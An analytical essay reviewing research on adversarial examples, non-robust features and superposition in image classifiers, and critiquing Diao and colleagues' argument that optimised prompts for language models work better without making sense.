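All these experiments used supervised learning, in which people label each training image. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked whether non-robust features stay useful when a network learns in some other way. They point out that stamping a meaningless mark on training images of one class can make a classifier rely on the mark, so a pattern can help with classification without capturing anything about the objects in the pictures. They propose that a truly useful feature should help under many training methods.

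They compared supervised learning with three kinds of self-supervised learning, in which the training task comes from the images themselves:

- Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar outputs for two altered versions of the same picture.
- Masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches.
- Diffusion trains it to remove added noise.

Li and colleagues used the method of Ilyas and colleagues to make robust and non-robust versions of two datasets. They trained a network on each version with each learning method, added a linear classifier on top, and measured its accuracy on ordinary test images. To make the learning methods comparable, they divided each accuracy by what the same method achieves when trained on the original images. A score of 1 means the features are as useful as the whole images.

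On CIFAR-10, the robust features scored at least 0.791 under every training method, while the non-robust features scored as low as 0.307. The contrast was stronger on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. The non-robust features scored 0.645 under supervised learning, 0.141 under diffusion and 0.074 under contrastive learning, while the robust features scored 0.880, 0.861 and 0.775 respectively. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one training method.

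This comparison may understate how informative non-robust features are. The non-robust images look like mislabelled photographs with a faint pattern added. A supervised network learns the pattern because nothing else in the images predicts the labels. A self-supervised network is trained without labels until the linear classifier is added, so its training strongly favours the visible content over the pattern. It may have scored low because it ignored the pattern.

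A further experiment in the paper's appendix largely avoids this problem. Li and colleagues attacked the self-supervised networks themselves, starting from random noise so that the resulting pictures contained patterns but no other objects. A new contrastive network trained on patterns from a contrastive network reached 60.02% accuracy on CIFAR-10. A supervised network trained on the same patterns reached only 18.71%, even though it had the labels and there were no visible objects to interfere. Patterns from a diffusion network gave 31.08% with diffusion and 14.07% with supervised learning. For masked image modelling, the figures were 22.19% and 12.02%, so there was little to learn under either method.

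Adversarial examples also transferred poorly between training methods, even when the networks had the same design, but they transferred well between three supervised networks of different designs. Some transfer between training methods was still possible. An attack on the contrastive training objective lowered a classifier's accuracy only from 78.51% to 70.31%. When Li and colleagues simplified the attack to only push the network's output away from its output for the original image, accuracy fell to 33.20%. Attacking the classification loss directly lowered it to 0.78%.

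I don't think these results show that the features are unreal. Ilyas and colleagues claimed that non-robust features help to classify images, and a feature can do that without also helping to fill in hidden patches. But the results do limit how far the claim extends, which matters for prompts because language models learn mainly by self-supervision, predicting missing or next words in text. Among Li and colleagues' methods, masked image modelling is the closest to how BERT and RoBERTa are trained, and it produced the weakest evidence of useful non-robust features. Extending the claim to language models therefore requires evidence from language models themselves.

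### Do they mean nothing to people?

Even if people cannot see what an attacker changed in a picture, the network might be responding to a small part of something that people also use in their own vision.

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) proposed that non-robust features are often "entangled" with robust ones, meaning that both depend on the same part of the picture. For example, a person recognises a dog by its overall shape, but a network might also respond to the fine texture of the nose, which means little to a person on its own and is easy for an attacker to disturb. The alternative is that a non-robust feature is an accident of the dataset that has nothing to do with dogs, such as the faint grid left by a particular camera.

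To tell these possibilities apart, Springer and colleagues trained networks on altered images whose labels followed a fixed rule, so that only non-robust features pointed to the right class. They then tested the networks on robustified images, in which only robust features should be informative. If the non-robust features were accidents of the dataset, they would be useless on these images, and the networks would do worse than guessing because training had paired the robust features with the wrong labels.

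On a nine-class version of ImageNet, the networks got between 21.8% and 24.4% right on images made with robust networks, where chance is about 11.1%. On CIFAR-10 they got only 11.1% to 14.3%, where chance is 10%, so the ImageNet result is the stronger evidence for entanglement. That evidence depends on the robustified images containing only robust features, but Crawford's group later found that such images still contain non-robust ones, which could produce the same scores without any entanglement. The experiment therefore makes entanglement plausible but does not establish how common it is.

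Springer and colleagues also found that networks share robust features more than non-robust ones. They made one set of test images that preserved the features of a standard network and another that preserved those of a slightly robust network. A separate standard network classified 58.3% of the first set correctly and 79.9% of the second. Many non-robust features may therefore be specific to one network, while slightly robust networks rely more on patterns that other networks also use.

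People can sometimes predict how a network will label an image that looks like nonsense. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), Buckner describes experiments by Zhou and Firestone in which people saw nonsense images that networks confidently label as objects, and guessed which label a computer would choose. They did well above chance for most of the images. Zhou and Firestone suggest that networks capture what things look like to people but cannot distinguish what something looks like from what it is. A person might agree that a pattern of stripes looks like a school bus without believing that it is one.

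This weakens the idea that adversarial images are meaningless in general, but it has less bearing on non-robust features. The images were visible nonsense rather than photographs with an invisible change. Choosing the most likely label from a few options is also easier than explaining what a network responds to. An earlier study is more relevant because it used altered photographs. These fooled people who saw them only briefly, and one picture of a cat came to look like a dog. This suggests that human vision under time pressure may be sensitive to some of the same changes as networks are.

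Buckner proposes that a predictive pattern can be an artefact, something the method of observation produces, rather than noise or a real property of the thing in the picture. For example, a lens flare in a photograph is a good guide to where the light is coming from, but the lens created the flare and it was never in the scene. Similarly, a network's processing might turn properties of real images into signals that predict the label but do not correspond to anything we would want to call a feature of cats or dogs.

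A feature that humans can't understand may be real or may be an artefact. Some birds have an additional type of colour receptor and can see real, striking patterns in plumage that looks uniformly dark to us. Buckner therefore suggests looking for the same feature with many different methods, since a feature that all of them find is less likely to be an artefact of any one. Another test is whether changing the feature changes anything else in the world.

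Li and colleagues' experiments can serve as the first of these tests, and their results are mixed. Non-robust features carry over from one network design to another, so they are not artefacts of a single architecture. They mostly do not carry over from one training method to another, so some may well be artefacts of supervised learning. The distinction does not affect a classifier's accuracy, because an artefact that reliably predicts the label is as useful as a real property of the object, but it matters to anyone who hopes to learn about cats from the network.

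### Superposition

More recent work offers another reason why an adversarial change might look like noise. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, defines superposition as a network's representation of more features than it has dimensions. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of a layer's outputs. A layer with 500 outputs has room for only 500 directions at right angles to one another, so if it stores 5,000 features, some of the directions must overlap. When the network reads off feature j, it gets

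$$v_j^\top h = a_j + \sum_{i\neq j} a_i\,(v_j^\top v_i)$$

where h is the layer's output, a_i is how strongly feature i is active, and v_i is its direction, with length 1. The sum is interference from the other features. On ordinary images it is small, because few features are active at once.

An attacker can make this interference large. In an invented example, 50 features each overlap with the "cat" feature by 0.1. An ordinary picture of a dog activates two of them at a strength of 0.5, which adds 0.1 to the reading for "cat". If an attacker activates all 50 at a strength of 0.2, the interference is 1.0, as much as a fully active "cat" feature would give. Each of the 50 might be something familiar, such as a curve or a patch of fur, but together they look like noise because they have only their overlap with "cat" in common.

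In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested this idea in small networks that had to store 100 features in 20 dimensions. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced superposition. In a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, a strong attack raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351, although a weaker one-step attack raised it only to 128. Gorton and Lewis estimated these features with a second network, because nobody can read them directly from a real network.

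*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) went further and predicted the form of the attacks. In its artificial task, the changes found by a standard attack closely matched those calculated from the overlaps between features, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. When the network had enough dimensions to keep all its classes apart, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. The theory also gives a reason why attacks transfer between networks. Correlations in the data influence which features overlap, so networks trained on the same data can end up with the same weaknesses. Attacks transferred 5% of the time when the inputs were uncorrelated and 98% of the time when strong correlations forced the networks into similar arrangements of features.

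The match was weaker in realistic classifiers. Stevinson and colleagues used the overlaps to predict how an attack would affect the scores of the classes it was not aimed at, then compared the predictions with the actual effects. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when they squeezed the ten classes into two dimensions, but 0.16 with ten dimensions. They conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but is not the only possible cause.

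For Ilyas and colleagues, whether a feature is robust depends on how its value responds to small changes in the image, whereas for Stevinson and colleagues, the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on what it overlaps with. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) tried to combine the two accounts. In a small network with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, adversarial training removed exactly the 70 weak ones, which Elimadi had designated as non-robust. But the strong features were 30 times as large as the weak ones, so an attack of a given size was bound to affect the weak ones more. The result shows that the two accounts are compatible, but it doesn't show that real networks work this way.

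Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found evidence against a simple link between superposition and fragility. If superposition were the main cause of fragility, adversarial training should always reduce superposition. In their experiments, it cut the estimated number of features by up to 60% on tasks with ten classes, but as much as doubled the number on tasks with two. Larger networks also tended to gain features. Gorton and Lewis's result may reflect only the case where the task is hard for the network's size, since ImageNet is hard for a network as small as a ResNet-18.

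Superposition also has to explain why a new network can learn from altered images with the wrong labels. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the alterations contain interfering combinations of "genuinely useful circuits", but they do so in one sentence and do not test the idea. If they are right, people fail to understand an alteration because it mixes many features, though each feature may be intelligible on its own. Language models probably have superposition too. Stevinson and colleagues note that one version of Llama 3 has to distinguish more than 128,000 tokens using 4,096 dimensions.

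It still holds that a classifier trained with labels can pick up faint patterns that a person looking at the picture would not notice, and that these patterns can help it classify new pictures. How much they help depends on the attack used to isolate them and on how the network was trained. It remains unclear whether they are meaningless in any deeper sense, because a pattern that looks like noise may consist of parts or mixtures of things that people recognise.

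## The argument that a useful prompt need not make sense

Diao and colleagues applied the idea of non-robust features to language models in one paragraph near the end of their paper. The rest of the paper is about how to search for prompts when the model is a paid online service. GPT-3, the model in most of their experiments, ran on OpenAI's servers, and users could get its predictions but could not see its weights or gradients. AutoPrompt needs gradients, so it can't be used with such a model. The other option, fine-tuning (training the model further on labelled examples of the task), would have required users to upload those examples to OpenAI.

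The details of the search explain both why people can read the prompts and why the prompts don't form sentences.

### Where the words come from

The search chooses words from a short list of candidates, which Diao and colleagues took from the training sentences. To build the list, they cut each sentence wherever two neighbouring words did not seem to belong together. They measured this with pointwise mutual information:

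$$\mathrm{PMI}(a, b) = \log \frac{p(ab)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

Here p(a) and p(b) are the frequencies of the two words, and p(ab) is the frequency of the pair. If the words occurred independently, the PMI would be 0. Suppose a text of 10,000 words contains "clinical" 20 times, "trial" 10 times and "clinical trial" 8 times. The pair is then 400 times as common as expected by chance, and its PMI is about 6. If "of" occurs 400 times, "patients" 50 times and "of patients" 4 times, the pair is only twice as common as expected, and its PMI is about 0.7. With a threshold of 3, the method would keep "clinical trial" together and cut between "of" and "patients".

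The pieces that occurred often enough became the candidates. Diao and colleagues normally used 100 of them, because longer lists made the search unstable. A candidate can be a phrase, but the full-length prompts in the paper consist of 50 single words each.

Diao and colleagues' prompts are readable because the candidate list for their search contained only whole words from real sentences. AutoPrompt chooses from the model's whole vocabulary, which includes pieces of words, and one of the prompts Shin and colleagues print contains "concretepathic", which Diao and colleagues' search could not produce. The readability of Diao and colleagues' prompts is therefore not evidence about what language models respond to.

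### How the search learns

A prompt has a fixed number of slots, usually 50, which go in front of the input. Each slot has its own probability distribution over the candidates, so with 100 candidates the search has 5,000 probabilities to adjust. To produce a prompt T, it draws a word for each slot separately. The probability of the whole prompt is therefore a product:

$$P(T) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p_{i,j_i}$$

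where n is the number of slots and j_i is the candidate drawn for slot i.

The aim is to lower the expected loss, which is the average loss over all the prompts the search might draw. Without the model's gradients, the search can't calculate directly how a change of word would affect the loss. It uses a policy gradient instead, a technique from reinforcement learning that depends on this identity:

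$$\nabla_{p_i}\,\mathbb{E}_T[L(T)] = \mathbb{E}_T\big[L(T)\,\nabla_{p_i}\log P(t_i)\big]$$

L(T) is the loss with prompt T, and t_i is the word in slot i. The right side contains the loss but not its gradient, and the other factor depends only on the search's own probabilities. Anyone who can see the model's outputs can therefore estimate the right side by drawing prompts, measuring the loss with each, and averaging.

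With only a few draws, this estimate is very noisy. To reduce the noise, Diao and colleagues subtract the average loss of the I prompts drawn in the same round:

$$g_i = \frac{1}{I-1}\sum_{k=1}^{I}\big(L(T^{(k)}) - \bar{L}\big)\,\nabla_{p_i}\log P(t_i^{(k)})$$

A word becomes more likely if the prompts that contain it do better than the others in the round. The update changes the probabilities to p_i − ηg_i, where η is the step size, then adjusts them so that they lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1.

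For example, take a single slot with three candidates, A, B and C, each with a probability of 1/3. The search draws A, which gives a loss of 0.9, and then B, which gives a loss of 0.5. The average is 0.7, so A is 0.2 above it and B is 0.2 below it. In Diao and colleagues' formulas, the factor ∇log P is 1/p for the drawn word and −1/p for every other word, where p is the probability of the drawn word. Here that makes 3 and −3. With a step size of 0.1, the update is:

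| Word | Term from drawing A | Term from drawing B | Sum | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 | −0.2 × −3 = 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.33 − 0.12 = 0.21 |
| B | 0.2 × −3 = −0.6 | −0.2 × 3 = −0.6 | −1.2 | 0.33 + 0.12 = 0.45 |
| C | 0.2 × −3 = −0.6 | −0.2 × −3 = 0.6 | 0 | 0.33 |

B rises by as much as A falls, and C stays the same because it was not drawn. Averaging the raw losses instead would have raised C to 0.47 and left B at 0.32 after the same two draws, even though B did well and C was never drawn.

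In the real runs, each loss belongs to a whole prompt, so all 50 words get the same credit. A useless word becomes more likely if it happens to be drawn with good ones. Further draws tend to even this out, but Diao and colleagues limited the search to 8,000 calls to the model in their RoBERTa experiments, so some words in a finished prompt may be there by luck.

The search also picks the word in each slot independently. Suppose "very good" and "not bad" are both useful phrases, and the search gives equal probability to "very" and "not" in one slot and to "good" and "bad" in the next. Half of its draws will then be "very bad" or "not good". It can settle on a phrase only by becoming nearly certain of each word, and the loss does not reward words for fitting together. With 100 candidates for each of 50 slots, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts, and very few make sense. The search therefore probably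 never tried a sensible one, so its result does not show that nonsense works better.

### The scores

Diao and colleagues tested the method on eleven classification tasks. Seven were general ones, such as judging film reviews, and four used specialised texts, such as medical abstracts. For each task, they had 16 labelled examples per class to search with and another 16 per class for validation. They compared the learned prompts with handwritten prompts, with in-context learning (labelled examples placed in the prompt) and with fine-tuning. These were the average scores:

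| Model | Handwritten prompt | In-context learning | Learned prompt | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Ada | 28.0 | 32.2 | 36.4 | 37.8 |
| GPT-3 Babbage | 35.6 | 38.1 | 43.0 | 40.7 |
| GPT-3 Curie | 38.1 | 41.6 | 44.8 | 45.0 |
| GPT-3 Davinci | 44.0 | 49.8 | 55.0 | 57.2 |
| RoBERTa-large | 36.4 | 39.2 | 45.8 | 51.5 |

The four GPT-3 models range from Ada, the least capable, to Davinci, the most capable. All five models are far weaker than current ones, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. The averages mix accuracy with two other measures, F1 and the Matthews correlation. F1 combines the share of a class's members that a model finds with the share of its finds that are right. The Matthews correlation is 0 for guessing and 100 for perfect answers.

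The learned prompts beat the handwritten ones on every model, by 6.7 to 11.0 points. Fine-tuning usually scored higher still, but with Davinci it cost $423, compared with $162 for the prompt search. Babbage was an exception only because fine-tuning scored 5.2 on one task, compared with 40.2 for the learned prompt.

Much of the improvement came from tasks on which the handwritten prompt did very badly. In one, the model had to decide whether a sentence answers a question. Davinci got 28.0% right with the handwritten prompt and 56.2% with the learned one. Guessing at random would get 50%, and reversing every answer Davinci gave with the handwritten prompt would get 72%. This task alone contributes 2.6 points of Davinci's average gain of 11.0. On film reviews, where the handwritten prompt already worked well, the learned prompt raised accuracy from 86.7% to 89.3%.

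A later attempt to reproduce the results found smaller gains. In *Projection-Free Evolution Strategies for Continuous Prompt Search*, Cai, Huang and He (2026) reran the method on RoBERTa-large, using the seven general tasks and five random seeds. The learned prompts averaged 48.5, down from 53.7 in the original paper, while handwritten prompts averaged 46.5. The learned prompts did worse than the handwritten ones on two tasks. On one of these, which has three classes, they got 25.8% right, less than guessing would. Cai and colleagues attribute the lower scores partly to the method's sensitivity to the random seed.

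Other results suggest that the prompts do more than fit the examples used to find them. Diao and colleagues took a prompt learned on one set of film reviews and found that it also helped with film reviews from another collection and with product reviews, without any further search. However, all three tasks use the label words "great" and "terrible", so a prompt that only corrected the model's preference between those two words could also have carried over. Deng and colleagues found that their gibberish prompts could also be used with language models other than the one that had produced them.

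The position of the learned words also matters. When Diao and colleagues put them in the middle of the input instead of at the start, Babbage's average dropped from 43.0 to 32.0, below the handwritten prompts. They suggest that words in the middle may break up the input's meaning.

### What the prompts look like

The paper prints four short prompts along with an input that each one helped the model to classify. One is the prompt for the sentence about the friends and the analysis. Two of the others are:

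| Task | Prompt | Answer without it | Answer with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether one sentence implies another | "got because people during go N or work both support come also" | Implied (wrong) | Not implied (right) |
| Naming the role of a sentence in a medical abstract | "go such time part event city use found season play news people" | Results (wrong) | Background (right) |

In the first case, one sentence reports that a doctor said a child had died, and the other states that a doctor's parents had killed him. In the second, the sentence expresses doubt about whether some patients would benefit from antifungal treatment. Neither prompt has any visible connection to its input.

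These prompts are only twelve words long, though. The best settings used 50 words on nine of the eleven tasks, and the appendix prints prompts of that length for the same four inputs. Two of them are full of technical words. The one for medical abstracts begins "group treatment study placebo was during clinical significantly after weeks" and later mentions patients, symptoms and blood. Most readers would guess that it had something to do with clinical trials, even though it is not a sentence and contains "was" four times.

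This doesn't show that the search preferred relevant words. If the candidates came from medical abstracts, 50 words drawn at random from the list would look about as relevant. The short medical prompt is harder to explain, since "city" and "season" are unlikely to be among the most common words in such abstracts. Diao and colleagues do not comment on the difference.

### The argument in four premises

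Diao and colleagues describe most of their prompts as "readable but in-comprehensible", and then turn to the work of Ilyas and colleagues for an explanation. Their argument has four premises, the last of which is also its conclusion:

1. Neural networks use features that mean nothing to people but still work on new data.
2. The learned prompts mean nothing to people but still make the model more accurate.
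3. The prompts work for the same kind of reason as the features.
4. Forcing a prompt to have meaning may remove useful information and so lower accuracy.

They state all of these except premise 3, which they imply by placing the two cases side by side. The argument needs premise 3 because, if prompts work for some other reason, the image experiments show only that networks can use things people don't understand. They would give no particular reason to expect that requiring a prompt to make sense makes it work less well.

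Premise 1 is well supported for image classifiers trained on labelled pictures, but less so for networks that learn without labels, as RoBERTa and GPT-3 mostly did. Premise 2 depends on the scores above and on Diao and colleagues' own reading of the prompts, since they did not ask other people what the prompts meant. They did not test premise 3.

The image experiments are a partial precedent for premise 4. Adversarial training, which discourages non-robust features, lowered accuracy on ordinary images by a few points. The precedent is only partial because adversarial training changed what the network learned, whereas a constraint on prompts limits the input without changing the model.

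Diao and colleagues support premise 4 only by saying that it agrees with earlier work by Shin and colleagues. That work compares AutoPrompt's prompts with handwritten ones, with mixed results, but does not test a requirement that prompts make sense. BERT correctly named the kind of music an artist plays 55.4% of the time with AutoPrompt's prompt and 0.75% of the time with a handwritten one. When it had to complete "is the capital of", it was right 73.9% of the time with the handwritten wording and 40.2% with AutoPrompt's prompt. Shin and colleagues also noticed that the prompts found for RoBERTa tended to contain more irrelevant words than those found for BERT, yet RoBERTa recalled fewer facts. This is weak evidence because the two models differ in other ways, but it does not suggest that irrelevant words are a sign of a better prompt.

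### What it means for a prompt to make sense

Premises 2 and 4 both depend on what counts as meaning, and the paper is inconsistent about this. In a table comparing methods, Diao and colleagues mark both their own prompts and AutoPrompt's as "interpretable", although Shin and colleagues wrote that AutoPrompt's prompts lack interpretability. The table is meant to contrast prompts made of words with soft prompts. In that sense, any list of words is interpretable, including the ones that Diao and colleagues later call incomprehensible.

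It helps to separate four properties:

| Property | What it requires | Sample prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | The prompt consists of ordinary words | "go such time part event city use found season play news people" |
| Fluent | A language model finds the prompt probable as text | "The cat sat on the mat" |
| Task-relevant | The prompt's meaning, as a person understands it, bears on the task | "defy trademarks of namesake manufacturer", for naming the maker of a product |
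| Interpretable | A person can tell what the prompt makes the model do, and why | "It was", followed by a blank, for judging film reviews |

The prompt about the city and the season is readable but has none of the other properties. AutoPrompt found the trademark words for RoBERTa. They are clearly about manufacturers, although nobody would write them in that order.

Whether a prompt is interpretable depends on the model as well as the text, because a reader can understand a prompt without knowing what it makes the model do. RoBERTa classified 77.2% of film reviews correctly when each was followed by "It was", so a reader who guesses that this prompt makes the model judge the film is probably right. Diao and colleagues' handwritten prompt for classifying citations in scientific papers, "What is the intent?", is just as easy to understand, but RoBERTa's F1 score with it was only 12.3 out of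 100.

A strange prompt may also be easier to understand than it looks. In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) found that experts could reliably identify the most influential tokens in machine-made prompts after the fact. This is a step towards interpretation, although it doesn't explain why those tokens matter.

By these definitions, the learned prompts are readable but not fluent. Some of the longer ones are relevant to the topic of the task. Nobody can tell from the words alone whether the learned prompts are interpretable. Premise 4 could therefore refer to several different constraints. A search that required fluency could return the sentence about the cat, and a search that required relevance could return a list of medical terms. Each requirement would rule out different prompts, so one might lower accuracy while another did not.

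### The modest claim and the strong claim

The paper claims that a prompt can be useful without making sense. It also makes the much stronger claim that making sense reduces accuracy. If a nonsensical prompt outperformed the others, that would support the first claim, but it would not show that a prompt loses accuracy by making sense.

One good example is enough to prove the modest claim, but the strong claim requires comparing the best sensible prompts with the best prompts of any kind, using the same effort to find each.

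One version of the strong claim is true by definition. Let M be the set of prompts that make sense, V^T the set of all prompts of T tokens, and R(z) the score of a prompt z. Then

$$\max_{z\in M} R(z) \;\le\; \max_{z\in V^T} R(z)$$

because every prompt in M is also in the larger set. If the best prompt of all happens to be nonsense, a search limited to sensible prompts must miss it.

This inequality settles little in practice, because no search tries every prompt. A smaller set may be easier to search, and Diao and colleagues found that a shorter list of candidates made their search more stable. With RoBERTa, their prompts averaged 45.8, while AutoPrompt, which searched the whole vocabulary, averaged 40.8. The two methods also differ in other ways, so the gap does not prove that the shorter list helped, but it does show that a method limited to far fewer words can still score higher.

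The score R is also only an estimate. With 16 examples per class, some prompts will do well by chance and then fail on new inputs. Diao and colleagues think this kind of overfitting explains why their method beat AutoPrompt, and they report that methods with access to gradients overtook theirs when there were more training examples. If requiring prompts to make sense excluded many of those that did well by chance, it could lower the score on the training examples and still raise accuracy on new ones. The requirement could therefore lower accuracy on new inputs by a lot or a little, or even raise it, and only an experiment can show which.

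### Tests that the paper left out

The obvious way to test the strong claim is to run the same search twice, once as before and once with a penalty for prompts that are not fluent or not relevant. Diao and colleagues did not do this, but other researchers have built searches of the second kind. *Explaining Patterns in Data with Language Models via Interpretable Autoprompting* (2022), for example, describes a search that keeps its prompts fluent as it improves them.

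The modest claim also lacks a control. The learned prompts put up to 50 words in front of the input, and almost any 50 words might have helped. Diao and colleagues could have checked this by drawing words at random from the same candidate list, a comparison other researchers later made with their own methods. If random words had done just as well, the prompts would still have been useful without making sense, but the choice of words would have contained no "useful information" for a constraint to remove.

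The comparison with handwritten prompts is also uneven. The handwritten prompts were zero-shot and not adjusted to the data, while the learned prompts were found and validated using 32 labelled examples per class. Some of the learned prompts' advantage may therefore come from the labels rather than from the freedom to be meaningless. Against in-context learning, which also uses labelled examples, their average advantage on the GPT-3 models shrinks from about eight points to about four. It would have been fairer to write twenty sensible prompts for each task, score them on the same labelled examples and keep the best.

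Finally, Diao and colleagues studied how the prompts affect the model using salience maps, which shade each input word by its influence on the answer. In the sentence about the friends and the analysis, the darkest words were "won't" and "let alone". These are good clues to whether the sentence is acceptable, because "let alone" normally needs a negative before it.

But the paper shows these maps only for inputs where the prompt corrected the model's answer, and it does not count the inputs where the prompt made a right answer wrong. When Babbage had to decide whether one sentence implies another, its accuracy rose from 51.2% to 53.1%, or about five more correct answers on the 277 test pairs. A prompt that corrected 40 answers and spoiled 35 would have produced the same gain. On the task of judging whether sentences are acceptable, the Matthews correlation with learned prompts was 2.8 for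 Babbage and 4.6 for RoBERTa, hardly better than guessing. With results this weak, one correct answer about the friends could easily be luck.

If the maps are accurate, they also fit poorly with premise 3. In the theory of Ilyas and colleagues, the network relies on a pattern that people can't make sense of, whereas the salience maps show the model relying on "won't" and "let alone", words a person would look at too. The meaningless prompt leads the model to use meaningful features of the sentence.

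## Whether an optimised prompt resembles a non-robust feature

Premise 3 of Diao and colleagues' argument is that meaningless prompts work for the same kind of reason as non-robust features. But a feature is a function of the input, and it helps a classifier because its value varies with the label. Each prompt that Diao and colleagues found stays the same for every input in a task, so it can't vary with the label.

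### A fixed prompt is not a feature

Suppose we treat a prompt as a feature anyway, one with the value c for every input. Its correlation with the label is

$$\mathbb{E}[y \cdot c] = c\,\mathbb{E}[y]$$

With balanced classes, half the labels are +1 and half are −1, so E[y] is 0 and the correlation is 0 whatever c is. Ilyas and colleagues require a useful feature to have a correlation above zero. They also rescale every feature to a variance of 1, which is impossible for a constant because its variance is always 0. If the classes are unbalanced, the correlation can be nonzero, but the constant then only acts as the bias b, a separate term in their framework that favours the same class for every input.

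The film-review classifier shows what a prompt can do instead. Let s(x, z) be the log probability of "great" minus the log probability of "terrible", given the review x and the prompt z. The classifier answers "positive" when s is above zero. This score has two parts:

$$s(x,z) = b(z) + g_z(x), \qquad b(z) = \mathbb{E}_x[s(x,z)]$$

The first part, b(z), is the model's average preference for "great" given prompt z. The second, g_z(x), depends on the review. It has a mean of zero and, once scaled to a variance of 1, it meets the definition of a feature. Each prompt therefore determines a feature but is not itself one. Changing the prompt can change the model's average preference, how its output varies with the review, or both.

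Here are four reviews with invented scores:

| | No prompt | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive review 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Positive review 2 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Negative review 1 | −0.8 | −0.2 | −1.2 |
| Negative review 2 | −1.4 | −0.8 | −1.8 |
| Correct answers | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Standing preference b(z) | −0.6 | 0 | −0.6 |
| Usefulness of g_z, after scaling | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.96 |

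Prompt A adds 0.6 to every score. This corrects the model's classification of the second review without making the model better at telling good reviews from bad ones. Prompt B doesn't change the model's standing preference, but makes the model respond more usefully to the text. Diao and colleagues mostly report accuracy and similar metrics, which can't distinguish these two effects.

A weaker version of premise 3 could still be true. A meaningless prompt might lead the model to rely on non-robust features of the input, making g_z both more useful and more fragile. One could test this by making small changes to the inputs and checking whether the prompt makes the answers easier to reverse.

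Ishibashi, Bollegala and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Discrete Prompts*, did something close to this. The task was to decide whether one sentence implies another, and they edited the second sentence by hand. Some edits kept the correct answer the same and others reversed it. RoBERTa with AutoPrompt's prompts was fairly robust to both kinds, while RoBERTa fine-tuned with a handwritten prompt lost a lot of accuracy on the edits that reversed the answer. This is the opposite of what the weaker premise predicts, but it is poor evidence either way because AutoPrompt had little accuracy to lose. On the larger of the two datasets, it was right 37.7% of the time before any edits, and guessing among the three labels would get about 33%.

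### One change for every image

The image counterpart of a fixed prompt is a universal perturbation, a single small change that pushes almost any photograph towards one chosen class. *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (Park, Wei and colleagues, 2021) compared these perturbations with ordinary adversarial ones, which an attacker computes separately for each image.

The universal changes made more sense to people than the ordinary ones. When magnified, they showed recognisable pieces of the target class, such as the heads of cats and dogs or the outlines of cars, and the most recognisable patches had the strongest effect on the network. The universal changes also kept some of their effect when shifted sideways, whereas the ordinary changes did no better than chance when shifted by more than eight pixels.

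Park and colleagues then repeated the random-label experiment of Ilyas and colleagues on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. A new network reached 74.5% accuracy on normal photographs when each training image had its own adversarial change, but only 23.2% when the changes were universal. In between, accuracy mostly fell as each change had to work on more images. It was 57.4% with 8 images per change, 34.3% with 16 and 19.1% with 256.

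So in images, a change that has to work for every input relies less on non-robust features and looks more meaningful. If the same were true of prompts, a fixed prompt would be unlikely to contain much useful information that people can't read. The parallel is loose, though, because a universal perturbation pushes every image towards one class. A prompt that only shifted b(z) would do the same to its inputs, but it could not do well on balanced data unless the model had a bias to correct.

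### Small changes to text

Whether a feature is robust depends on Δ, the set of changes an adversary may make. For images, researchers broadly agree that Δ should contain changes too small to see. Text has no equivalent set, because every changed word is visible. Adding a single "not" can reverse the meaning of a page, while reordering a list of keywords may not matter to a reader.

Researchers have each chosen their own changes to test on prompts. Ishibashi and colleagues shuffled or deleted tokens, while others replaced one token at a time. These changes are random, whereas the definition of a non-robust feature concerns the worst change allowed. If shuffling a prompt lowers accuracy, that shows the prompt is fragile, but not that an adversary could make it favour an incorrect label, as the definition requires.

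So premise 3 can't be checked against the definition, but we can still test whether strange prompts behave like non-robust features. If they do, small changes should stop them from working more easily than they stop natural prompts. Strange prompts should also often work on other models, since models trained on similar data should learn similar patterns. And a new model trained on strange prompts should learn something that helps it with ordinary text.

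### Evil twins and brittleness

Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2024), in *Prompts have evil twins*, took readable prompts and searched for garbled ones that would do the same job. They judged sameness by what the model writes. If p* is the readable prompt and p is a candidate, the distance between them is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence

$$d_{KL}(p^*\|p) = \mathbb{E}_{d\sim P(\cdot|p^*)}\big[\log P(d|p^*) - \log P(d|p)\big]$$

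where d is a response that the model writes to p*. The distance is zero if both prompts make every response equally likely. To estimate it, Melamed and colleagues had the model write 100 responses to the readable prompt, then searched for the prompt that made those 100 responses most probable. The term log P(d|p*) doesn't depend on p, so the search can ignore it.

Their search, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, works much like AutoPrompt's. It gave better results when it started from a readable guess that GPT-4 made after seeing the 100 responses. For "Name two ways to aerate soil", one twin was "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno". Its distance from the original was 3.7, compared with 19.4 for GPT-4's suggestion, "How can I aerate soil in my garden?" This means a typical response to the original is about 40 times less likely after the twin and more than 200 million times less likely after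 the suggestion. The second figure is so large because small differences at each token multiply over a whole response.

The main experiment used the model Vicuna-7B and 100 prompts from a public collection of instructions. The twins that started from a GPT-4 guess were closer to the original than GPT-4's suggestions in 92% of comparisons. This is weaker evidence against readable English than it sounds, because the search worked to reduce this distance over many rounds, while GPT-4 had no feedback.

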